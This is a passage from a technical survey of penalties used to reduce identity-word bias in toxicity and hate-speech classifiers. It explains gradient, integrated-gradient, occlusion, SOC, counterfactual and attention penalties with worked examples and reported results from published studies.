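The gains on real comments are much less certain. Liu and Avci report a maximum variance of 0.012 over the five runs. Taken literally, this would be a standard deviation of 0.11, much larger than the rise in F1 from 0.728 to 0.752. If they meant that the spread itself was 0.012, the rise is twice the spread. Among real comments with identity words, false positives fell from 11 to 8 per thousand comments and false negatives rose from 57 to 58. This fall in false positives is much smaller than the templates suggest.

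These figures are mainly of historical interest, because the network is tiny by current standards and had no pretraining. When Wang and colleagues penalised integrated gradients on BERT, individual unfairness and the disparity in false negatives fell, but the disparity in false positives grew.

Squared attribution penalties are still used, now on far larger models. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalise the attribution of a direction inside the network that represents a concept, instead of the attribution of a word's embedding. One of their examples is a résumé-screening model, which may represent an applicant's gender but should not base its score on it. They used such a penalty to make language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters less prone to agreeing with the user, and report that the models kept their general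 capabilities.

### Derivatives of derivatives

A gradient penalty requires second derivatives, which measure how the output's gradient with respect to the embedding changes with each weight.

The smallest possible example is a logistic model of a one-word text. Let the word's embedding be a single number x = 1 and the model's only weight w = 1, so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx)) = 0.731

The gradient with respect to the embedding is

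g = ∂p/∂x = w × p(1 − p) = 0.197

and a penalty on its square is g² = 0.039. To find out how the penalty changes with the weight, apply the chain rule:

∂(g²)/∂w = 2g × ∂g/∂w

∂g/∂w = p(1 − p) × [1 + wx(1 − 2p)] = 0.106

The quantity ∂g/∂w is a second derivative of p, taken once with respect to the embedding and once with respect to the weight. The penalty's derivative is 2 × 0.197 × 0.106 = 0.042.

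Suppose the text has the label "toxic". The task loss is −log p, and its derivative with respect to w is −(1 − p)x = −0.269. With a penalty strength of 10, the total derivative is −0.269 + 10 × 0.042 = 0.147. A gradient step with learning rate 0.1 lowers w from 1 to 0.985 and p from 0.731 to 0.728. Without the penalty, the same step would have raised w to 1.027 and p to 0.736. The two derivatives cancel at a penalty strength of about 6.5. Below that, the model still learns to treat the word as toxic, but more slowly.

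The same formula shows that penalising the plain gradient can increase a word's weight. At w = 2, the probability is 0.881 and ∂g/∂w is −0.055, so a step that reduces the penalty increases w. This happens whenever w exceeds about 1.54, because the curve has flattened enough by then that a larger weight gives a smaller gradient. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) describes a related failure, in which the gradient is zero at all the training points but the output still varies with the irrelevant feature.

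Integrated gradients avoids the reversal in this model. With a baseline of x = 0, where p is 0.5, the word's score is p − 0.5 by completeness. The derivative of its square with respect to w is 2(p − 0.5) × p(1 − p)x, which is positive for every positive w, so the penalty always reduces the weight. But a one-word text is a special case because the whole difference in output is assigned to that word. With several words, dividing the difference among them requires the gradients along the path, so the penalty's derivative again includes second derivatives of the model.

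In a real network, software computes these derivatives with two backward passes through the model. The first finds the gradient with respect to the embeddings. The second goes back through that calculation to find how the squared gradient depends on the weights. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) traces this procedure to 1992 work by Drucker and Le Cun, who penalised the gradients on all the inputs to improve a network's accuracy on new data. Because the penalty is a single number and training needs only its derivative with respect to each weight, the software never has to write out the full table of second derivatives, which would be impossibly big for a large model.

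Integrated gradients still requires considerable computation because it repeats both passes at every point on the path. Each point added roughly half a minute to Liu and Avci's training time.

Liu and Avci held the embeddings constant, which removes only part of this work. In the one-word model, the penalty then changes w but not x. Training still requires the mixed derivative ∂g/∂w, but no longer requires ∂²p/∂x², which would be needed to update the embedding. They give two reasons for this choice: it reduces computing time, and differentiating through the blending step would break the guarantees of integrated gradients. The second reason is hard to follow, since completeness is a property of any given model's scores, however the model was trained.

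The embeddings still adapt, because the task loss keeps updating them while the penalty changes the weights in the layers above them. The nearest neighbours of "gay" among the embeddings were mostly swear words in the ordinary classifier, whereas the nearest in the penalised one was the padding token that fills up short comments.

A gradient penalty can train a network built from ReLU units because the slope of the network's output depends on the weights. For example, w₂ × ReLU(w₁x) has slope w₁w₂ wherever w₁x is positive, so changing w₁ changes the slope. A common worry is that the output is made of linear pieces, and within each piece the second derivative is zero, but that derivative is with respect to the input, not the weights. Ross and colleagues used ReLU networks throughout. Etmann found that the penalised loss jumps where an input crosses from one piece to another, but argues that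 averaging over a batch keeps the jumps from doing much harm.

### Why the strengths differ so much

Liu and Avci used a penalty strength of 10⁶. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000 and went up to 10⁶ in one experiment, while Wang and colleagues searched from 0.01 to 100 for their gradient penalties. These numbers are a poor guide to how severe each penalty is, because the strength multiplies a quantity whose scale depends on how the researchers defined it.

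- *Squares or norms.* A score of 0.001 has a square of 0.000001, so a squared penalty needs a strength of 10⁶ to add 1 to the loss, where a penalty on the absolute value needs 1,000.
- *Sums or means.* Averaging over 128 embedding entries instead of adding them up divides the score by 128 and its square by 16,384.
- *Probabilities or logits.* At a probability of 0.99 the gradient of the probability is about a hundredth of the logit's, and its square a ten-thousandth.
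- *Which texts count.* "Gay" appears in about 0.5% of the Wikipedia comments. A penalty on that word averaged over all comments is 200 times smaller than one averaged over the comments that contain it.

The plain gradient also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten leaves the model's predictions unchanged but makes its gradients ten times smaller, so a squared penalty needs a hundred times the strength to have the same effect. Input × gradient does not change, because the two changes in scale cancel, and neither does integrated gradients if the baseline is scaled too.

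Even allowing for all this, a strength of 10⁶ is severe for Liu and Avci's penalty. A single score of 0.272, the average for "gay" before the penalty, would add about 74,000 to the loss, whereas a coin-flip guess has a task loss of 0.69. Even a score of 0.001 would add more than that guess does. The penalty therefore leaves almost no room for any measurable attribution, and it is somewhat surprising that F1 did not fall.

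A penalty strength that works in one study therefore may not suit another. Ross and colleagues recommend raising the strength until the penalty and the task loss are about the same size, and found that a tenfold error made little difference. Much higher strengths reduced their model to random guessing. They advise against choosing the strength by accuracy on held-out data, because such data usually share the misleading pattern. Liu and Avci, however, chose it by F1 on held-out comments with the same skew, so their procedure did not favour a fair model over an unfair one.

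### Which output to differentiate

Many classifiers compute a score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same amount to every score therefore does not change the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this amount can vary from text to text, which changes the gradient of each score without changing the predictions or the loss.

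For a penalty this is a loophole. Let x be 1 if a word is present and 0 if not, and suppose a classifier computes

toxic score = 2x, non-toxic score = 0

The word raises the toxicity probability from 0.5 to 0.881. Subtract 2x from both scores:

toxic score = 0, non-toxic score = −2x

The probability with the word is still 0.881, but the gradient of the toxic score is now zero. A penalty on that gradient would also be zero, even though the model relies on the word as much as before. Training can easily produce this result. The penalty lowers the word's weight in the toxic score, which makes the predictions worse, and the task loss then corrects them by lowering the word's weight in the non-toxic score.

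*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem in practice by altering VGG19, an image classifier, in this way. Heatmaps computed from the altered model's class scores consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while those computed from its probabilities did not change.

The remedy is to penalise the gradient of a quantity that a common shift cannot alter. The toxicity probability qualifies, and so does its logit, which is the difference between the toxic and non-toxic scores. Unlike the probability, the difference does not pass through the final softmax, which flattens when the model is confident. Penalising the sum of the two scores' squared gradients also works. If the gradients are a and b, a common shift can reduce that sum only to (a − b)²/2, which is zero only if the gradient of the difference is zero. A classifier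 with a single output score avoids the problem because it has no second score to absorb the shift.

Liu and Avci differentiated the toxicity probability, and Ross and colleagues differentiated the log probabilities, so neither penalty has this loophole. *ToxiTrace* (2026), a training method for detecting toxicity in Chinese text, also avoids it by using the gradient of the log probability. It raises the gradient's norm on toxic words and lowers it on harmless ones. Occlusion can have the same loophole if it compares single scores. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy when testing a model by deleting parts of its input.

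### Avoiding second derivatives

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) avoids second derivatives by penalising a score computed in the forward pass. The score comes from contextual decomposition, which splits the values in every layer into a part β from chosen words and a part γ from everything else. This split is exact for linear layers, but nonlinear layers need a rule for dividing their output. At the last layer, β + γ equals the class scores, and β is the contribution of the chosen words. The penalty is the absolute difference between β, converted to the probability scale, and a target such as zero. Because computing the penalty requires no gradients, one ordinary backward pass is enough.

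Rieger and colleagues say contextual decomposition saves time and memory, but it used more of both than the plain gradient penalty in their test on digit images with grey squares. An epoch took 17.1 seconds with contextual decomposition, 11.2 with the plain gradient penalty and 4.7 without a penalty. They report that contextual decomposition does have the advantage when the early layers are frozen and only the last ones are trained, as is common with pretrained models.

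Their test on text used film reviews. They altered the training reviews so that "she" appeared only in positive ones and "he" only in negative ones, then trained a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. On test reviews without this pattern, accuracy was 64.2% with ordinary training and 78.0% with the penalty. This shows that the penalty can remove a planted association with gendered words, but the natural association between "gay" and toxicity is messier. They did not test a gradient penalty on the same reviews, so the result does not show which of the two penalties works better on text.

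The penalties were compared with each other on images. In one test, the colour of a digit gave away its class in training, and the colours were inverted for testing. Accuracy was 0.2% with the plain gradient penalty, the same as with no penalty, and 31.0% with the contextual decomposition penalty. Random guessing would give 10%. All the penalties did well on the grey squares, which sit in the corners of the image, apart from the digit. Identity words may be closer to the harder colour test, since their meaning depends on the words around them.

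In their other experiment on bias, Rieger and colleagues used the penalty to make a model place more weight on race rather than less, so that it could learn how race relates to features such as age. The task was to predict from criminal defendants' records who would reoffend. An ordinary network wrongly classed 47% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, against 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the model changed these rates to 44% and 23%. With the penalty, the rates fell to 39% and 20%, and accuracy rose by a percentage point. The rates for black defendants varied by three or four points between runs, so the narrowing of the gap from 25 points to 19 is suggestive at best.

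## Penalties built from deleting the word

Occlusion penalties also avoid second derivatives, because the score is the difference between two model outputs. Kennedy and colleagues built two such penalties for BERT, one using plain occlusion and the other using sampling and occlusion (SOC).

### Sampling the surrounding words

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, developed SOC to explain predictions. Their objection to plain occlusion was that a word's score depends on the rest of the sentence. If a review calls a film "not interesting", deleting "interesting" makes the text less negative, so occlusion treats "interesting" as a negative word. SOC estimates what the word contributes on average across the contexts in which it plausibly appears:

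φ(w) = average of [s(x̂) − s(x̂ without w)]

Here s is the classifier's score and x̂ is the text with new words around w. For "gay" in a social media post, the steps are:

1. Mask the words in a window around "gay", but keep "gay" itself and the rest of the post.
2. Fill the window with words sampled from a language model, which takes "gay" and the rest of the post into account.
3. Run the classifier on the new text, run it again with padding in place of "gay", and take the difference.
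4. Repeat with other samples and average the differences.

Jin, Wei and colleagues trained the language model on the classifier's own training texts, so the neighbouring words it samples reflect how writers in that dataset use the word. They tested the scores by comparing them with the word weights of a linear model. For a BERT classifier of film reviews, the correlation was 0.63 for SOC and 0.22 for plain occlusion.

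Kennedy and colleagues square the SOC scores of the sensitive tokens in a text and add them to the loss:

loss = task loss + α Σ φ(w)²

Their s is the hate score minus the non-hate score, both taken before the softmax, so shifting both scores equally cannot mask a word's effect. They chose the 25 penalised group names, including "muslim", "gay" and "women", from the most heavily weighted words in a linear classifier. To save time, they used five samples and a five-word window in training, but twenty samples and a twenty-word window when explaining a finished model.

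On the Gab data, an epoch took about 5 minutes without a penalty, 13 with plain occlusion and 20 with SOC, and SOC increased memory use by only 7%. Liu and Avci's penalty made training 30 times slower.

### Results on Gab and Stormfront

Kennedy and colleagues trained classifiers on 24,353 Gab posts, of which 2,027 were hateful, and tested them on another 1,586. They also ran each classifier on 12,500 New York Times articles containing the group names. They assumed that these articles contain no hate speech outside quotations, so accuracy on them is one minus the false positive rate. The table gives averages and standard deviations over 10 runs, in per cent.

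| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | News accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 69.9 ± 1.7 | 66.8 ± 7.0 | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8 ± 4.8 |
| Word removal | 67.6 ± 2.8 | 60.1 ± 6.6 | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8 ± 3.8 |
| Occlusion, strength 0.1 | 60.6 ± 1.8 | 69.7 ± 3.6 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4 ± 4.3 |
| SOC, strength 0.1 | 70.2 ± 2.5 | 69.0 ± 3.0 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 5.0 |
| SOC, strength 1 | 64.3 ± 3.1 | 69.4 ± 3.8 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1 ± 2.6 |

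A classifier that never flagged anything would score 100% on the news articles, so news accuracy means little without the other columns. Word removal and plain occlusion both cut false alarms on news by more than half but lost about four points of F1 on Gab. Word removal lost them by missing more hateful posts, and occlusion by wrongly flagging more harmless ones.

Many of the ranges overlap, but they show the standard deviation of single runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. SOC at strength 0.1 raises F1 by 1.6 points, which is about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference and could easily be chance. It also raises accuracy on news by 5.4 points, or about 2.5 standard errors. At strength 1 the gain on news is 12.3 points, or about seven standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. SOC at strength 1 also has an F1 3.2 points above word removal,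 or about 2.6 standard errors, at the same news accuracy.

Comparing the two penalties at the same strength favours SOC. At 0.1, its F1 is 5.4 points above plain occlusion's, but it leaves many more false alarms on news, so it may just be the weaker penalty. At strength 1, where the two are about equal on news, SOC's lead in F1 shrinks to 2.5 points, or two standard errors. This is weak evidence that SOC loses less accuracy for the same benefit.

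The Stormfront results are less informative because ordinary BERT already scored 92.3% on the news articles. SOC at strength 1 and plain occlusion both raised this to 95.4%, and SOC hardly changed F1.

Kennedy and colleagues also report that "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by average SOC score, while words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose by several hundred. Part of the fall is a direct result of the training, because the penalty is itself computed from SOC scores. The news articles are better evidence because they test the classifier's decisions.

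Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments with the original code and got lower scores on Gab. Ordinary BERT had an F1 of 60.1 and news accuracy of 70.5%, word removal had 57.8 and 84.4%, occlusion had 56.5 and 90.2%, and SOC at strength 0.1 had 64.2 and 74.6%. SOC again had the best F1, but at that strength it removed few false alarms. They did not try strength 1 on Gab. On Stormfront, strength 1 gave news accuracy a point lower than without a penalty.

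They reported a recall of 66.2% for SOC and 56.0% for word removal, a slightly wider gap than in the original. They concluded that they could not reproduce SOC's advantage in recall, but they appear to have done so, and only the absolute scores failed to match.

Results on other datasets are mixed. On a set of tweets that Purohit and colleagues added, SOC at strength 1 reached an F1 of 66.4, compared with 51.6 for ordinary BERT, and raised both precision and recall. Plain occlusion did slightly better, at 69.1. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) used the SOC penalty as a baseline for their own method in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*. On English tweets about women, the penalty raised the average AUC on template sentences from 71.0 to 78.1 but lowered F1 on real tweets from 70.2 to 60.5. On a dataset of tweets about many groups, it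 lowered the template AUC from 69.4 to 56.2. Its results were also less stable than those of their method, with a standard deviation over ten runs of 37% against 13%. When they left "woman" and "women" off the list of penalised words, F1 on the tweets about women fell to 43.7.

### How SOC leaves room for context

Kennedy and colleagues suggest that SOC keeps more accuracy because it lets the model use the context of a group name. A small model shows how this can work. Let I be 1 if a text names a group and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if it contains a demeaning phrase such as "are vermin", which is hateful about people but harmless about rats. Suppose that the classifier's score is

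s = a·I + b·D + c·I·D

The number c measures how much the group name and the demeaning phrase together add to the score beyond what each adds alone, and it should be large in a good hate speech classifier. Removing the group name lowers the score by a if the demeaning phrase is absent and by a + c if it is present. Plain occlusion penalises both amounts, so a strong penalty pushes both to zero, and therefore c as well. The classifier would then score a demeaning phrase the same whether it described people or rats.

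SOC replaces the demeaning phrase with sampled words. If 10% of the samples contain such a phrase, the SOC score is the same for both texts:

φ = a + 0.1c

This is zero if a = −0.2 and c = 2, so the classifier can avoid the penalty and still use the combination of the group name and the demeaning phrase. The name lowers the score by 0.2 on its own and raises it by 1.8 next to the phrase. For a post that otherwise has a hate probability of 0.5, the name alone would reduce the probability to 0.45, and the combination would raise it to 0.86 even with b = 0.

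Which weights satisfy the penalty depends on the sampled contexts. On a site where half the neighbours of a group name are demeaning, φ would be a + 0.5c, so if c = 2, satisfying the penalty would require a = −1. The bare name would then be substantial evidence that a post is harmless, so the classifier would still be relying on it.

In practice SOC still penalises the combination somewhat. With five samples, the number containing a demeaning phrase varies by chance, so the estimated φ is often not zero even when the true average is. In the example with a = −0.2 and c = 2, the expected squared penalty is c² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 5 = 0.072, compared with 3.24 for the hateful text under plain occlusion. If the demeaning phrase lies outside the window, it stays in every sample, and SOC penalises the same φ of 1.8 as plain occlusion.

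### A limit on the effect of swapping groups

Plain occlusion has an advantage that SOC gives up. Let x be a text, x′ its counterfactual text, and m the version that both become when the sensitive token is masked. "I am gay" and "I am straight", for example, both become "I am" followed by padding. Their occlusion scores are

o = f(x) − f(m)

o′ = f(x′) − f(m)

Subtracting one from the other removes f(m):

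f(x) − f(x′) = o − o′

and therefore

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ |o| + |o′|

If the two scores are 0.05 and −0.03, the outputs differ by 0.08, the largest difference that scores of those sizes can give. With one counterfactual text, this difference is the individual unfairness. A penalty that makes both occlusion scores small therefore ensures that the individual unfairness is small. Kennedy and colleagues compute occlusion on the logit. A change in the logit changes the probability by at most a quarter as much, so the probabilities differ by at most (|o| + |o′|)/4.

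A gradient penalty gives no such guarantee. Suppose z runs from 0, the embedding of "straight", to 1, the embedding of "gay", and the output is 3z² − 2z³, the S-shaped curve from earlier. The gradient is zero at both words, but the outputs are 0 and 1. Penalising integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline does not give the guarantee either, because the difference between two texts' outputs can be attributed to "I" and "am", whose scores the penalty ignores.

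The guarantee has three conditions.

- *The masked texts must be identical.* A tokeniser may split one group's name into more pieces than another's, which leaves different amounts of padding. Masking one word at a time also fails if the text names the group twice, although masking all the sensitive tokens together, as Wang and colleagues do, solves that. Some counterfactuals change other words as well: Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple".
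- *Both scores must be small.* Training lowers the scores on the texts in the dataset, and the counterfactual text usually isn't one of them. A group that the training texts seldom mention may still have large scores.
- *The scores must come from plain occlusion.* In the example above, suppose that one group's name has a = −0.2 and c = 2, and another's has a = 0 and c = 0. Both have an SOC score of zero, but next to the demeaning phrase their scores differ by 1.8.

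The freedom that lets SOC use context therefore also lets it treat groups differently in the same context.

### Deleting or substituting

If the aim is equal outputs for counterfactual texts, training can penalise the difference directly. In the counterfactual logit pairing that Garg and colleagues introduced, each training comment gets one random counterfactual text, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the two logits:

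loss = task loss + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

In terms of occlusion scores on the logit, a substitution penalty acts on |o − o′|, while an occlusion penalty acts on o and o′ separately. The occlusion penalty is stricter because it penalises group names even when they all raise the logit equally. A substitution penalty lets the classifier use the fact that a comment mentions some group. This can be useful because hate speech targets groups by definition, but it can also leave harmless comments about any group with higher scores than comments about none.

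As intended, the method reduced the average gap between counterfactual texts. On real non-toxic comments of at most ten tokens, the gap fell from 0.140 to 0.007 at strength 1 and 0.002 at strength 5. Counterfactual data augmentation reduced it only to 0.127. AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both got a toxicity of 0.14, compared with 0.61 from the blind model.

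The training appears to have made the words on the list nearly interchangeable. The average cosine similarity between their embeddings, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, rose from 0.25 to 0.87. The gap for words that Garg and colleagues held out of training fell only from 0.091 to 0.076.

The classifier also caught fewer toxic comments. At strength 5, it missed 83 toxic comments with identity words that the baseline had caught, and caught 20 that the baseline had missed. The share of toxic comments caught also varied more between identity words. The average difference between words rose from 0.082 to 0.112, while the corresponding difference for non-toxic comments halved.

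### When groups should not be equalised

One reason for the missed comments is that swapping the identity word can change whether a comment is toxic. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which people use as an insult, and "That's so straight", which they don't. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 newly missed comments and none of the 20 newly caught comments had an asymmetric counterfactual.

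They tried to protect these cases by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, where asymmetric pairs should be rarer, but this did not work. At strength 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, almost as if the penalty had covered them. The embeddings had converged anyway, so the classifier could not easily distinguish the two words in toxic comments either.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, filter the pairs instead. A post telling Mexicans to go back to their country stays hateful if it names Hispanics, but makes little sense if it names women. They use the language model GPT-2 to calculate the probability of each version, and training equalises the classifier's outputs for the original and only those counterfactuals that are at least as probable. They reason that a stereotype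 makes one group's name much likelier than others in the sentence expressing it.

Human judgements support the filter only moderately. When annotators chose which of two substitutions better preserved a sentence, they agreed with the model 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The filter probably also drops many harmless pairs, because replacing a common group name with a rare one usually makes a sentence less probable regardless of its meaning.

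On Gab, the filtered version had an F1 of 73.3, the same as ordinary BERT, while applying the penalty to all non-hateful posts reduced F1 to 70.0. On New York Times sentences, the standard deviation of false positive rates across groups was 2.4 points with the filter, 7.7 without it and 6.6 for ordinary BERT. On Stormfront, F1 rose from 78.5 to 82.0 with the filter.

It is less clear that the classifier learned when to treat groups differently. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured the gap on stereotyped sentences, where they argue that outputs need not agree. If the filter preserved those differences, the gap on these sentences should be larger with the filtered penalty than with the unfiltered one. It was about the same on Gab (0.75 against 0.76) and smaller on Stormfront (0.42 against 0.56). They count the smaller gap as an improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the reason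 for filtering. The gains in F1 suggest that the filter removes nonsensical training pairs, which would be useful even if it doesn't help the classifier handle stereotypes.

### The version for language models

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, apply the same principle to a language model's predictions of the next word. Their method first prompts the model to reveal which groups it associates with a situation, then builds sets of prompts that differ only in the group. Fine-tuning minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far several probability distributions differ from their average:

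JSD = (1/n) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here pᵢ is the distribution over next words for prompt i, and p̄ is the average of the n distributions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over words of pᵢ × log(pᵢ / p̄). Suppose a prompt about a woman in a hospital gives "nurse" a probability of 0.8 and "doctor" 0.2, and the same prompt about a man gives the reverse. The average is 0.5 for each word, and the JSD is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4 = 0.19. The JSD is zero only if the prompts give identical predictions.

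The reported results are on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of stereotypes on which a score of 50 means no preference between stereotyped and less stereotyped sentences. Llama-2's gender score fell from 60.3 to 54.1 and its race score from 67.6 to 55.6, while its average on a set of general language tasks fell only from 52.3 to 52.0. The effect on other groups was uneven. After BERT was trained on gender and race, its age score rose from 55.2 to 63.2, further from 50.

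These models are small or old by current standards, and the experiments did not include toxicity classification. Asymmetric pairs also remain a problem. Lan and colleagues note that a model should associate churches more with Christians than with people of other religions, and they leave separating harmless associations from harmful ones to future work.

### Whether the benefit survives further fine-tuning

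Many developers start from a model that someone else has fine-tuned. If a penalty's effect lasted through further fine-tuning, one team could apply it and others could benefit without needing a list of sensitive tokens. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They trained it with a plain occlusion penalty on one dataset, replaced its final classification layer, then fine-tuned it on another dataset without the penalty.

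The table gives their results for transfer between Stormfront and Gab. FPED is the disparity in false positives on template sentences, as defined earlier. News accuracy is again measured on harmless New York Times texts. The figures are averages over six runs.

| Training | Gab: F1 | Gab: FPED | Gab: news | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: FPED | Stormfront: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.6 | 20.0 | 72.1 | 53.7 | 11.5 | 73.1 |
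| Penalty in the final training | 43.4 | 4.2 | 81.2 | 51.5 | 3.8 | 83.7 |
| Other dataset first, no penalty | 47.8 | 14.0 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 8.3 | 77.0 |
| Other dataset first, with penalty | 49.9 | 12.2 | 75.3 | 56.4 | 6.9 | 81.2 |

Compared with ordinary training, the transferred model has a much lower FPED and no loss of F1. But most of that reduction comes from the additional data, since it also appears when the earlier training had no penalty. The penalty's own contribution is the difference between the last two rows. For FPED, this is under two points in both transfer directions, which is within the variation between runs. News accuracy after transfer to Stormfront shows the clearest gain, rising from 77.0 to 81.2 with standard deviations of only 1.1.

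The effect was stronger when both stages used halves of the same dataset. On Gab, FPED was 17.7 when the earlier training had no penalty and 10.0 when it had one. Penalising the final training directly gave 4.8. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues accept that transfer does not match a direct penalty, but recommend transfer for its convenience.

They attribute whatever part of the effect survives to small gradients. After training with the penalty, the occlusion scores of group names were small, and so was the gradient of those scores with respect to the model's weights. Small changes to the weights at the start of the next fine-tuning therefore hardly affect the scores. They expected freezing the weights to preserve the effect better, but while it raised news accuracy from 75.3% to 84.5% on Gab, it lowered it from 81.2% to 64.6% on Stormfront. Freezing also reduced F1 on both.

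Transfer also failed in one of the harder tests. They trained a model on Stormfront and a set of tweets, to reduce bias against group names and African American English at once, then fine-tuned it on Gab. Its accuracy on news was 68.4% or 65.8%, depending on the mitigation method used for the tweets, compared with 72.4% when the earlier training included no mitigation.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, are more pessimistic about changing a model before fine-tuning. They found that adding random noise to BERT's embeddings barely changed the resulting toxicity classifiers' bias, and that the share of toxic mentions in the fine-tuning data explained more of it. Random noise is a poor substitute for a penalty aimed at particular words, though. They also found, however, that removing identity words from the fine-tuning comments reduced bias only in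 a model without pretraining. They suspect that BERT keeps associations with these words from pretraining, so fine-tuning apparently does not overwrite everything.

Evidence from newer language models also suggests that earlier associations persist. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.94 between a language model's gender bias and its gender bias after being prompted to work out whom a pronoun refers to. But prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so this is a much easier test of persistence than fine-tuning. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) took weight changes that reduce bias in the base versions of Llama and Mistral and added them to the instruction-tuned versions, where they also reduced bias. Because the changes were added after fine-tuning, the experiment does not support the paper's conclusion that models fine-tuned from an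 unbiased base would be essentially unbiased too.

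## Penalties built from attention

Attention weights take the least computation to penalise, because the model already computes them and the penalty needs neither extra runs of the model nor second derivatives. Researchers have used these penalties to lower the attention that sensitive tokens receive, to spread attention over the whole text, and to steer it towards the words that human annotators gave as reasons for a label.

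### What an attention weight is

In each attention head, the model computes three vectors for every position in the text: a query, a key and a value. The weight that position i gives to position j depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √dₖ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here dₖ is the number of entries in a key, and the output is the weighted average described earlier, taken over the value vectors.

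In "I am gay", BERT's start marker gives a weight to each word and to itself. If we leave out the marker's own weight and the scaled matches are 1 for "I", 0 for "am" and 2 for "gay", the weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67.

### Lowering the attention on sensitive tokens

The most direct design adds the attention on the sensitive tokens to the loss:

loss = task loss + α × average attention on the sensitive tokens

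Wang and colleagues trained BERT with this penalty and found that it reduced several of their measures of unfairness. Attention weights are never negative, so the penalty needs no squares or norms. Training lowers an identity word's weight by changing the queries and keys. If the match score for "gay" falls from 2 to 0, its weight drops from 0.67 to 0.21, and the weights of "I" and "am" rise to 0.58 and 0.21.

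The penalty weakens as the attention weight a approaches zero, so small remaining weights are hard to remove. Its derivative with respect to the match is α × a(1 − a), which is 0.22α at a weight of 0.67 but only 0.01α at 0.01.

A bigger problem is that the penalty covers only the word's weight, but the word's contribution is that weight times its value vector. A weight of 0.6 on a value of 1 contributes as much as a weight of 0.06 on a value of 10. If the word helps to predict the labels, the task loss favours a larger value to offset the smaller weight. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, mentions a proposed correction that accounts for the size of these vectors.

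### How a word can bypass the penalty

The other problem is that information from different words mixes as it passes through the layers. By the top layer, the position next to "gay" may hold much of the information from "gay", and the marker can receive it from there.

Suppose each position holds one number, which starts at 1 for "gay" and 0 for the other words. In the bottom layer, "am" gives half its attention to "gay", so its number becomes 0.5, while the number for "gay" stays at 1. In the top layer, the marker gives 0.6 of its attention to "gay" and 0.4 to "am", so its number becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

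Suppose a penalty moves all the top-layer attention on "gay" to "am". The marker is then 0.5. If the classification layer's weight on the marker becomes 1.6 times as large, the prediction does not change. The penalty is now zero, although the model still relies on "gay" as much as before.

Penalising every layer and every head would block this route, because information moves between positions only through attention. If no other position attended to "gay" anywhere in the network, the prediction could not depend on the word, which would amount to removing it.

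Attention rollout is a possible compromise, since it follows the attention weights through all the layers to the marker. A penalty on rollout would account for the identity word's indirect influence on the marker through "am", but it would still ignore the size of the value vectors.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights do not show why a model made its prediction. They studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Their argument has two premises.

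The first is that if attention explains a prediction, it should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out, a form of occlusion. On newsgroup posts about sport, every figure was below 0.15. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

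Low agreement does not show which measure is wrong, and Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and leave-one-out are themselves insufficient explanations. But one of their comparisons suggests that the low agreement is largely due to the recurrent network mixing information between words. When they replaced it with a network that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

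The second premise is that if attention explains a prediction, different attention weights should produce a different prediction. In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that focused on "was" and gave the same output, 0.01. They argue that the two sets are then equally plausible explanations, but that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

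Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the evidence for low agreement but reject the argument from alternative weights.

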